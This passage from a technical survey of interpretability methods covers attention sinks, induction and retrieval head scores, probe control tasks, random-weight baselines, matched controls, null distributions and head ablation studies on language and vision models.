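| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

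In the first four models, the sinks took 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention on the image but supplied only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output norm. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the first is a share of the attention on the image alone, while the second compares the sinks with everything the head writes, including what it reads from text. Much of the question's attention goes to text, so the sinks' share of all attention is well below 0.7. The value vectors are more direct evidence, since a sink's was less than a tenth as long as the median image token's in these models.

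The researchers also edited the sinks' key vectors so that they no longer attracted attention. Accuracy in the four models changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. But the most-attended image token, which was never inside the box before the edit, was inside it on 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model. Redirecting the sinks' former attention to the rest of the image raised the attention on the target by up to 2.6 times in one model, without making its answers more accurate.

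In Gemma-4, a similar-looking pattern mattered. Most of its layers use a sliding window, which lets a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens. The question's tokens can't reach the usual sink at the start of the text, and a few image tokens take its place. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length, and their contribution is at least as large as the head's whole output. Where it is larger, the other contributions partly cancel it. When the researchers shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window, attention on the strongest image token fell to between a fifth and a third of its former level. A smaller image is also coarser, so the window may not account for all of the drop.

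The evidence that Gemma-4 depends on these tokens is more mixed than the table suggests. The key edit changed Gemma-4-12B's output substantially on V*, but far less on HR-Bench, another set of high-resolution images, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues have not found out why. The edit also left most of the sinks' attention in place in Gemma-4, so it was a poor test of what the model would do without the sinks.

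### One pattern, two computations

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) proposes that an attention sink can serve either of two purposes. In an "adaptive NOP", named after the "no operation" instruction in assembly language, a head attends to a token with a near-zero value vector in order to write nothing. In a "broadcast", a head attends to a token with a substantial value vector and so writes the same information to many positions. Both appear as a vertical stripe on an attention map.

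The value vectors distinguish them. Suppose a head gives a sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The other tokens can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution, so the norm of the sink's value vector can be at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With 95% of the attention on the sink, V = 1 and δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.07. If a head attends this strongly to the sink and still writes almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be close to zero.

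When a head broadcasts, every position attends to the same token and so receives a multiple of the same vector, which gives the matrix of outputs a rank of about 1. Low rank alone would not identify broadcasting, because the outputs also need to be large enough to matter.

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, each requiring one of the two behaviours. In the first, a single head had to reproduce some tokens and output zero for others. For the tokens that required zero, it learned to attend to a token whose value vector was almost zero. In the second, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one token to every position. Its first layer attended to that token, whose value vector was as long as the others. The outputs had a rank of about 1.

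They then found both signatures in DINOv2-G, a large pretrained vision model. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of normal length and outputs with a rank close to 1. This evidence comes from toy models and image models, so we don't yet know how often each kind occurs in language models.

Their interventions also complicate the idea that a token is unimportant if it contributes nothing. Setting the value vector of a NOP-like sink to zero made little difference to the model's later representations, as expected. Blocking attention to the same sink was disruptive, because softmax then moved the attention to other tokens that did contribute. In the vision-language models, the attention taken from the image sinks went back to the text sink, whose value vector is about as short and points in nearly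 the same direction. That would explain why removing the image sinks had so little effect.

### Copying without prefix matching, and the reverse

Relying on the prefix-matching score to identify induction heads can lead to errors in both directions. Şahin and colleagues encountered one kind when they tried to train models that could not copy. They added the average prefix-matching score of all the heads to the training loss, which penalized the usual induction-head attention pattern.

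With the penalty computed on random sequences, the models learned to avoid the pattern there but still showed it, and still copied, in natural language. With the penalty computed on the training text, the scores fell on both kinds of text, but the models could still repeat random sequences. Their heads had learned to attend one position later than an ordinary induction head does.

In "Dealers buy vintage cars and restore vintage", such a head would attend to "and" instead of "cars". It can still predict "cars" because an earlier head may have written into the stream at "and" that the previous word was "cars". The prefix-matching score would be close to zero because it counts only attention to "cars". A copying score could also fail, because it measures whether attending to "and" promotes "and", but this head promotes "cars".

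Şahin and colleagues concluded that penalising an attention pattern was the wrong approach, and instead removed the incentive to copy. Their HAPAX method excludes every token that completes a repeated pair from the training loss, about 32% of the training text. At the end of training, a 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference over the first 5,000 training steps, so the drop was due to the choice of tokens and not merely to having less training signal.

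The HAPAX model also illustrates the second kind of error. The researchers took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output at the last token with its average. For six of the ten, this made the right token more likely, which means these heads had been suppressing it. Two of the top ten heads in the ordinary model did the same. These counts come from one training run of each model, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But they fit the case of L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which has a high prefix-matching score and suppresses the token it attends to.

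Olsson and colleagues had accounted for this problem by requiring that an induction head also make the attended token more likely, which the prefix-matching score does not test.

### Retrieval heads that do not copy

The retrieval score requires the attended token and the generated token to be identical. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in France. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki" would do what the question requires but have a retrieval score of zero.

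Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed a score for such heads, called LOCOS. For each token j in the text, they take the head's contribution after the output matrix and measure how far it raises the logit of the right answer token:

φⱼ = u · (Aⱼ · W_O · vⱼ)

where Aⱼ is the attention on token j, vⱼ its value vector, W_O the output matrix and u the row of the unembedding matrix for the right answer. The dot product combines the attention weight with the length and direction of what the head writes. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Another gives it only 0.08 and has a φ of 1.3.

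They then add up φ over the needle and subtract the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length. If the needle has 20 tokens out of 1,000, they multiply the sum for the other 980 by 20/980. This cancels the contribution of a head that promotes the answer equally from every token. The final score is the average over the answer tokens that the model got right.

To check the scores, they ablated the top heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They replaced each head's query vector with an average one, so that the question no longer affected where the head attended. They then tested the models on NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark in which the answer depends on the needle's meaning. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

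| How the 50 ablated heads were chosen | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, computed on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score, computed on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attention on the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. So LOCOS found heads in Qwen3-8B that were needed for this task and that the retrieval score had missed. Simple arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed close to normal, so the ablation had not impaired the model generally.

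The score in the fourth row of the table compares the needle with the remaining text, as LOCOS does, but uses only the attention weights. It does far better than the retrieval score, so much of the improvement on Qwen3-8B comes from dropping the requirement that the tokens match. Across the six models, LOCOS clearly beat this attention-only version on three and roughly tied with it on two. The attention-only version was better on Gemma-3-27B, where it brought ROUGE-L down to 0.118 with 20 heads ablated, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

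Zhang, Yin and colleagues also improved on the retrieval score with another score based on attention. They measured how much attention the words of a question give to the documents that contain the answer, using 70 examples from a realistic question-answering task. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the retrieval score. (Chance would give about 1, as the model has 1,024 heads.) Removing their 32 heads made the model fail almost completely at finding needles, while removing the top 32 by the retrieval score did much less damage. Two scores based on attention can thus identify different heads as retrieval heads, so the term means little unless researchers say which score they used.

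LOCOS may also be circular. It selects heads that push up the right answer, so removing them might lower performance whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues responded by ablating the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer from outside the needle, and performance stayed near normal. This is somewhat reassuring, but a head can also get a negative score by pushing the answer down from inside the needle, much as L10H7 does with copied words. Removing such a head would probably not hurt retrieval, so the comparison is fair only if few of the ablated heads were of this kind.

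Another limitation is that φ measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head that passes information to a later head, which then writes the answer, may get a low score. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, which also captures indirect effects, only 2 of the top 10 in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top 10. They therefore recommend treating the top LOCOS heads as important together, but not necessarily individually.

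The results on other tasks were mixed. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. Across two benchmarks and six models, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing the heads with high retrieval scores did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1.

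### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights explain long before most of these scores existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied language classifiers, most of which had a single attention layer. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that for many inputs, very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction.

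In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set a classifier's highest attention weights to zero and checked whether its decision changed. They often had to remove many weights before it did. Fewer removals tended to be needed when the ranking used gradients (how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight).

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that weights substituted by hand are not ones the model would have produced, because the attention layer and the rest of the model train together. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, then gave each set of weights to a simpler model as fixed inputs. The original weights were generally more useful to the simpler model. On some datasets, a model with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so the attention weights had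 little to explain there.

The formula for a head's output shows how both sides could be right. If two tokens have the same value vector, the head's output is the same however it divides its attention between them. Alternative weights then don't make the original ones a wrong description of what the head did, but the exact split had no effect on the output. Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted weights that single out the inputs responsible for a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a plausible account could be useful even if it was not the only one.

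In 2020, Bastings and Filippova argued that methods designed to find which inputs mattered, such as gradients, should be used for that purpose. That advice still seems right for claims about a model's answer. The classifiers in the early studies are a poor guide to how often attention weights are misleading in a modern transformer, which has many layers and hundreds or thousands of heads. But in both kinds of model, attention weights leave out the value vectors, which is a problem.

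### Attention scores as a way to find heads

Attention scores are easier to justify as a way to choose which heads to study. Scoring every head takes little more than running the model on some text, whereas a careful study of one head can take weeks. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool built around this use. The tool plots all of a model's heads by scores the researcher chooses, on the reasoning that heads with extreme scores are often doing something interpretable. The researcher then picks a head and examines where it attends in many texts and which internal features account for that attention.

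Their version of the prefix-matching score uses ordinary text instead of random tokens. In Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, it led them to early heads that copy literally and later heads that do something looser. One later head matches rhymes. From "gleam" at the end of a line of verse, it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and then promotes another line break. The head works like an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens, but this attention adds nothing to its score because "gleam" had not appeared before. The score was good enough to find the head but would be a poor measure of how much induction it does.

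Luger and colleagues also warn against naming a head after one task. They examined a head that earlier work had found to select answers to multiple-choice questions, and none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. They think the head more generally picks out whatever the model is about to mention again, though they have checked only a handful of examples closely.

Attention maps over images can be useful in the same way once the sinks are removed. Zhang, Martin and colleagues used the map to choose which part of the image to show the model again at higher resolution. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the enlarged region missed the relevant object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned map. Across the models and benchmarks where they tried both maps, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one. For this to work,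 the attention only had to be concentrated near the right object, even if it did not explain the model's answer.

Even a strong and reliable attention weight can be hard to interpret from the tokens alone. Luger and colleagues describe a head that processed a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. They suspected that the head responds to places that don't belong together, so they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a", where the later head could read it.

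## Choosing what to compare a score with

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" was a control made by editing the text. Researchers can also keep the text the same, change the model, the labels or the choice of components, and recompute the score. The next table lists the most common comparisons of this kind.

| Comparison | A clearly higher real score rules out | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture with untrained weights | That the architecture and the data produce the score without training | Whether the model uses what the score measures |
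| Random components of the same trained model | That almost any trained component would score as high | Whether the chosen components stand out only for their size, layer or activity |
| Shuffled labels | That the procedure gives high scores even when activations and labels are unrelated | Whether an untrained network would score as high |
| Arbitrary labels that stay the same for each word | That the method succeeds by memorising words | Whether the information comes from training |
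| Random sets matched on size, layer and activity | That the effect comes from how much the researcher changed, or where | Any confound that nobody matched |

A score can pass one of these comparisons and fail another, so "better than random" means little unless the researcher says which random baseline they used.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Researchers used to judge these maps largely by eye, and a map that outlined the bird in a bird photo looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all.

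"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the first layer. It recomputed the saliency maps after each step. Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, gave much the same maps throughout, so its maps couldn't have depended much on what the classifier had learned. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should.

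Integrated gradients, another popular method, roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, so the bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, changed so much that the correlation with the original map soon fell to zero. Someone who looked only at the outline would have missed this. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also produced pictures much like some of the maps.

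In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new classifiers until the classifiers got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. These classifiers had memorised their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. If a saliency method gives the same map for such a classifier as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how images relate to labels.

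The result of the first test also depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, an accurate map and an edge map will look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. An accurate map should highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version of the test. The earlier failure is still a good reason not to trust a Guided Backpropagation map on its own, but it doesn't show that the method ignores the model on every kind of image. A second network trained on a different task is a more demanding comparison than a random network, because both networks have learned something.

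### Giving a probe arbitrary labels

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. It may succeed because the activations encode parts of speech, or because the probe has memorised which words are usually nouns. Many researchers compared their probes with probes on random networks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) added a comparison that measures how well the probe can memorise.

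They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag from the same 45 tags as the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Vintage" might always count as a verb and "restore" always as a pronoun. These labels have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

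Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their multilayer probes have a hidden layer, which lets them learn more complicated rules than a linear probe can.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

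The large multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it also learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising harder. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

Shuffling the labels example by example would not have exposed this problem. No probe can predict shuffled labels on new sentences, so every probe scores at chance, however much it can memorise. The control labels must be learnable, but only through the shortcut that the researcher suspects.

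*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they must detect something besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

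Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on arbitrary labels must come from the probe alone. The labels depend on which word is present, and a model's activations usually reveal that. Some of the control accuracy therefore comes from the activations, so subtracting all of it overcorrects for what the probe itself learned.

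High selectivity may be a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says, but it doesn't show that the model learned the property from context. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and ran them through untrained layers, and the linear probe still had a selectivity of 20.6.

### What passes through random weights

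An untrained network isn't empty, so some researchers might object that it is the wrong comparison. A random matrix tends to keep similar vectors similar, so patterns in the input can survive many random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a fully random copy of BERT, a well-known language model, and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive. The random network hadn't learned anything about sentiment, but it turned each word into a fairly consistent vector, so the average carried information about which words had appeared.

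The method in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's activations for readable features, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and untrained copies of them scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between embeddings that pass through the random layers. Each untrained copy's margin over chance was between 36% and 52% of its trained model's margin. A reader who saw only the trained scores and compared them with 0.5 would credit the whole margin to training.

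The objection therefore changes what the comparison means, but doesn't make it useless. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brains, calls its random-weight models a matched reference and distinguishes them from a permutation null. A permutation null breaks the link between activations and labels, so it tests whether they are related at all. A random-weight model keeps the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted probe, so it tests whether training adds anything to them. An effect can be large compared with the permutation null but negligible compared with the random-weight model.

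Other questions need narrower comparisons. To test a claim that individual neurons are meaningful, for example, a researcher can randomly rotate the activations at their layer, which mixes the neurons together but preserves every distance and angle between activations. If the mixtures look just as meaningful, the original neurons aren't special. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such a test requires no retraining and at most one run of the model, so researchers seldom have a good reason to omit it.

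*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that untrained transformers are systematically more likely to produce some outputs than others, and that faint traces of these biases survive training. Because the biases vary between untrained networks, it is safer to compare a score with several untrained copies than with one, and to give them fresh random weights instead of the ones the trained model started from.

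Some random-weight baselines are easy to beat. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) measured the modularity of GPT-2 small, meaning how far its attention heads divide into groups that work together. The trained model scored 0.176 and a random-weight copy scored 0.008. The grouping clearly comes from training, but the comparison doesn't show that the groups correspond to tasks, because the random heads were nearly uniform and almost any structure would have stood out against them.

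A surviving pattern could be in the data, in the model's own processing, or only in researchers' minds. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list distinguishing these as an open problem. They cite saliency maps and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because both give plausible results on untrained models. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

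### When the trained and untrained models tie

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studied SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. The paper trained linear probes to predict chemical properties from the network's activations on 32,054 molecules. Some probes were almost perfect. The classification probes fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so the procedure was sound.

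Then they built the same network with random weights and repeated the analysis. For drug-likeness, the probe explained 58.6% of the variance with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one. Training helped most with molecular flexibility, where it added 3.6 points, and for molecular size the probe did slightly better with the untrained network. They used only one random network, but testing more is unlikely to make differences this small important.

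Because the trained and untrained networks tie, these probe scores are no evidence that training taught SynFlowNet chemistry. The atoms and bonds in the input already determine the properties, and even a random network keeps enough of that information for a linear probe. Training still made a difference, since the trained network designs good molecules and the untrained one can't. The trained network might rely heavily on molecular size when it chooses the next reaction, even though the untrained network carries the same information and does nothing useful with it. Only an intervention could show whether the trained network uses the information that the probe finds.

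A tie may also reflect a test that is too easy. If the trained network scores 100%, there is no room for it to win. Hewitt and Liang found a near-tie of this sort when they compared ELMo's second layer with the untrained layers, both with a linear probe:

| Activations | Real task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on trained word embeddings | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

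Accuracy differs by 0.3 points and selectivity by 10.8. The probe had more trouble identifying individual words in ELMo's second layer, yet it tagged them about as accurately. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe must have relied on something the layer had learned. They also note that in 2018 Zhang and Bowman had distinguished trained from untrained networks by giving the probes less training data. With fewer examples, a probe can't memorise as many words, and the trained network's advantage becomes visible.

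### Matching the random set

Suppose a researcher turns off 40 features in the middle layers of a model, and its answer changes. Turning off one random feature in the first layer is a poor comparison, because turning off any 40 features in the middle layers might change the answer.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a more closely matched control. Their method sorts the features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into labelled groups such as "Texas" or "Austin". To test the labels, they suppressed the groups for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched answers. For each swap, they also drew random sets of features from outside all the labelled groups, matching the number of swapped features in each layer.

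| Type of question | Labelled groups switched the answer (%) | Matched random sets switched the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Painters' first names | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The random sets had as many features as the labelled sets, in the same layers, but the labelled features might still have had more influence on the output. Birardi and Paulo therefore also compared them with the most influential features, whatever their labels, taking enough to match the labelled features' total influence. These switched the answer at most 7.1% of the time. The two comparisons are good evidence that the labels capture something, though the evidence is weaker for painters, where most swaps failed.

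The random sets also showed that producing a particular new answer is a more trustworthy test than lowering the original answer's score. In three of the four types of question, the random sets lowered that score more than the labelled groups did, so random features would have looked better than labelled ones if Birardi and Paulo had measured only the drop. Producing a particular new answer takes a much more specific change than damaging the original, which almost any large disturbance can do.

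Changing the same number of features doesn't guarantee a change of the same size, because some features are far more active than others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features to the comparison set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the features under test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature that responds to a single token with five other features that have similar activations at the same positions. Removing the single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so strong activity alone doesn't explain the damage.

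Adding vectors can make a push larger, which is easy to overlook when comparing it with a push along a single vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a Llama model's activations along three feature directions at once. Each direction has a length of 1, and they are nearly at right angles, so their sum has a length of 1.79. At a strength of 10, the combined push is 17.9 long, compared with 10 for a single feature. The combination disrupted the model more than a single feature at the same strength, but this result held only in part when the lengths were equal. With a negative push, the combination damaged unrelated answers 20.8% of the time, the single feature 12.5% of the time, and a random direction never. With a positive push, the combination and the single feature caused no measured damage on the same test, while the random direction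 caused damage 2.5% of the time.

A matched control can also overturn a result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an experiment that pushed Llama-3.1-8B along a "harm" direction and flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test on 100 prompts and added 20 random directions of the same length. The harm direction flipped no replies, while the 95th-percentile flip rate for the random directions was 61% at one length and 83% at another. The random directions tended to erase the model's slight preference for one reply, which was enough to flip many replies, whereas the harm direction consistently shifted that preference to one side. The control showed that counting flips was the wrong way to measure the harm direction's effect.

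### The value that replaces what is removed

Researchers also use the word "baseline" for the value they put in place of whatever they remove, and the choice of value can decide which method wins a comparison. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined the deletion score, a common test of saliency maps. The test replaces an image's pixels in the order of importance that the map gives them, and the map scores well if the classifier's output for the class falls quickly. The replacement can be black, grey, noise or a blur. They found that the ranking of over 15 saliency methods, tested on more than 2,000 images, changed considerably with the replacement.

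The way a test changes pixels can affect which ones look important, even in a classifier that only multiplies and adds. Suppose the first pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 4, and the second has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the output by 0.4, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.9, so the second looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 2.0 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first measures how much each pixel's value contributes to the output and the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each pixel. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, replacement by zero favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and added noise favours the gradient alone.

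They then looked for a replacement that removes information but leaves an image the classifier can handle normally. None of the common ones did both. Replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images, and a classifier's output may fall because an image is strange, not because it has lost the important part. Many classifiers still made confident predictions on inputs made entirely of replacement pixels. Picard and colleagues offer a compromise, an image optimised so that it activates no features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with several replacements and trust only the rankings that stay the same.

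### A positive control that fails

A broken comparison can still produce a number that looks ordinary. Reblitz-Richardson encountered this when testing whether OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, bases its refusals on moral content. The researcher extracted directions from moral texts and called the three-dimensional space they span the "moral subspace". The test measured what share of another direction's length lies inside that subspace, from 0 to 1. A low share for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal and morality are separate.

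For the null distribution, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. At the last token before the model's reply, 95% of these scored below 0.557. The positive control was a set of directions known to be moral, each held out in turn and measured against the subspace. These scored between 0.40 and 0.47, too low to distinguish them from random directions, so a low score for refusal at that token would have been uninformative.

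The cause was a shortage of dimensions. OLMo's activations have thousands of entries, but at this token they vary along only a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Here each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of variation. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. The ratio at this token was 14.7. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, that fraction would be about 0.03, so a real moral direction would be easy to spot.

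The moral directions scored about the same as random directions, which is enough to invalidate the test. Reblitz-Richardson says that they scored lower, but that is a little too strong, because 0.557 is the 95th percentile of the random scores and a typical one would be about 0.45.

To check this, researchers can run the positive control at the same token and layer as the real measurement and compare it with the same null. If the control doesn't clearly exceed the null, they should measure elsewhere or use another method. A low participation ratio is a useful warning but can't replace this check. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, also had a low ratio, but the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the test could still detect something there.

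### A null that nothing can beat

In other models, the null distribution was so high that no real effect could exceed it. A few dimensions of a language model's activations can be far larger than the rest. One dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.4% for the largest dimension in OLMo-3. Random directions drawn to match this variance nearly all point along the dominant dimension, so they resemble one another.

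For example, suppose directions have two dimensions, and the first usually varies ten times as much as the second. Two random directions might be (10, 1) and (9, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, although their values in the second dimension are opposite. Dividing each dimension by its usual spread gives (1, 1) and (0.9, −1), which have a cosine of −0.05.

Cosines can't exceed 1, and the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. For the share of length inside the moral subspace, the 95th percentile in Qwen was 0.92. A researcher whose real score of 0.85 fell below this threshold might report that there was no relationship, even though the test could hardly have detected one.

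This problem is visible in the null itself, so researchers should report the null's value and not only whether the real score passed. They should also report how much of the variance the largest dimension accounts for. The usual correction is to divide every dimension by its spread. Reblitz-Richardson checked this on OLMo, which has no dominant dimension, and the conclusion was the same before and after. But the correction can also shrink real differences. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 against 0.10 for its controls after dividing by the spread, but 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55 after removing the dominant dimensions instead. When two reasonable corrections disagree, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at a different position or with a different prompt format, because no adjustment to the null can settle the question.

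## Testing a high-scoring head by removing it

A head's score can beat every baseline and null distribution even if the model doesn't need the head, so researchers also ablate the head and see how much worse the model gets. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Score every head and choose the few with the highest scores.
2. Ablate the chosen heads and measure how far the model's performance falls.
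3. Ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers, and repeat this for many random draws.
4. Compare the falls, using examples that played no part in choosing the heads.

The random heads come from the same layers because, in some layers, removing almost any head does damage.

### A worked case

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, followed most of this procedure on GPT-2 small. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn, chose the five whose removal hurt performance most on 100 examples, and measured the effect of removing them on 100 new ones. Huang chose the heads by this effect rather than by a copying or attention score, but the comparison with random heads works the same way.

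Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Removing a random head from the same layers lowered the log-probability by 0.051 on average, and none of 1,000 random draws reached 0.412.

This is good evidence that the model relies on these heads for the task, but not that they copy. Three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which need information from an earlier layer. These three might supply that information, or they might do something the model needs for any text. To test the second possibility, Huang measured the effect of the same five heads on addition problems. Removing them hurt copying more than addition by 0.139, but in a larger repeat the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random draws produced a difference at least as large. So there is little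 evidence that the heads are specific to copying.

Huang used log-probability because accuracy would have hidden much of the damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and removing a head can lower the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the top prediction. The model got none of the sums right, so its accuracy on them could not fall.

The code can also remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 joins the heads' outputs end to end and then multiplies them by the output matrix, which mixes them. Huang audited a program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after this mixing, and so removed part of every head's contribution. Its estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A simple check is to confirm that the code changes the chosen head's slice before the mixing and leaves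 every other head's slice unchanged.

### What to put in the head's place

Replacing a head's output with zero, its mean or its value on another input can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", each of which is right on half the prompts. One head adds 4 to the logit of the right name, and the rest of the model makes that logit 1 higher than the wrong name's.

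| Head's output | Right name's lead over the wrong one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5 | 100% |
| Replaced by zero | 1 | 100% |
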